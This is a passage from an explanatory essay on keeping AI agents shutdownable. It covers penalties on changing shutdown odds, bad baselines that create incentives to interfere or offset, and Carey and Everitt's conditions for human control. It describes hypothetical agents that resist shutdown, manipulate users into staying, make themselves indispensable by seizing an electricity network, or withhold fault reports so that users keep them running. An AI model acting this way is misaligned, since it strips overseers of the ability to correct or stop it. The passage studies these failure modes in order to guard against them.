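at each length, where k sets the size of the penalty. Free Resist moves the chance from 0.9 to 0.1, so it loses 0.8k, and Neutrality forbids it for any k above zero.

With this penalty, the agent needs to estimate the odds of shutdown but needs no concept of manipulation. The penalty also applies to accidental changes. If k is 2, the penalty for building the factory over the button is 1.78 paperclips, because the chance of early shutdown falls from 90% to 1%. The penalty exceeds the one paperclip the agent would gain, so it builds in the meadow. In Work or Steal, with honest work as the baseline, the penalty for theft is $1.96 and the gain is only $1, so the agent works.

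These results depend on a good choice of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes several bad incentives that a poor baseline can create. One is interference, where the agent prevents changes that other people or events would have caused. Suppose the baseline is the 10% chance of shutdown when the agent started work, and people then find a fault and raise the chance to 90%. The agent can now avoid the penalty for departing from the baseline only by bringing the chance back down, so a rule against changing the odds gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

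Offsetting is a different fault, in which the agent cancels the effects of its own good work. This can happen if the baseline is what would follow if the agent did nothing. People would probably replace an idle agent, so an agent that became popular by working well could escape the penalty by annoying its user.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment doesn't fully solve the problem. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing may cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for damage that the crash would also have caused. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests following the road as a better baseline, but notes that this is hard to define without reference to the task. For a model in the middle of a sentence, the equivalent might be to write whatever an honest assistant would write. Someone would then have to specify what that is, which brings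 back the complexity that Thornley finds in "resisting".

### Control without default odds

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, don't use default odds at all. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could manipulate a user who wants to leave, or it could open a new chat window after the user tells it to stop. They say that people keep control of shutdown if three conditions hold:

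- *Obedience*: the agent is certain to shut down if the person requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect it to be better for them than letting the agent continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not be expected to harm the person.

Without the third condition, an agent could meet the others and still make itself so indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network, that no sensible person would ask it to shut down.

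These conditions allow the chance of shutdown to change. For example, a tutoring program can meet all three even if it teaches so well that its student wants to keep it. But it breaks the second if its wording leads the student to overlook clear evidence of a serious fault. This is true even if the program picked the wording at random, because the conditions apply to what the agent does, regardless of its intent.

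Silence is harder to rule out, because a person's vigilance depends on the information they have, and an agent can control some of it. Suppose one program in a hundred has a fault that would do its user 10 units of harm, while each of the others gives its user 1 unit of benefit. If no program ever reports a fault, a user who hears nothing should expect a net benefit of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, so even a vigilant user can keep a faulty program running.

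Carey and Everitt also examine older methods that make an agent indifferent to the instruction it receives. They find that these methods preserve control only if an agent with no incentive to influence the instruction will leave the person vigilant. That condition may not hold in the case of the persuasive sentence.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes the three conditions on the agent as constraints, so it doesn't need the assumption. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is really good for the person, and developers who could specify that could build an agent to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the agent's plans, training the agent to explain the consequences of those plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. Advisers might notice a shift that the agent would miss, but they would have to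 check the sentence before the user read it.
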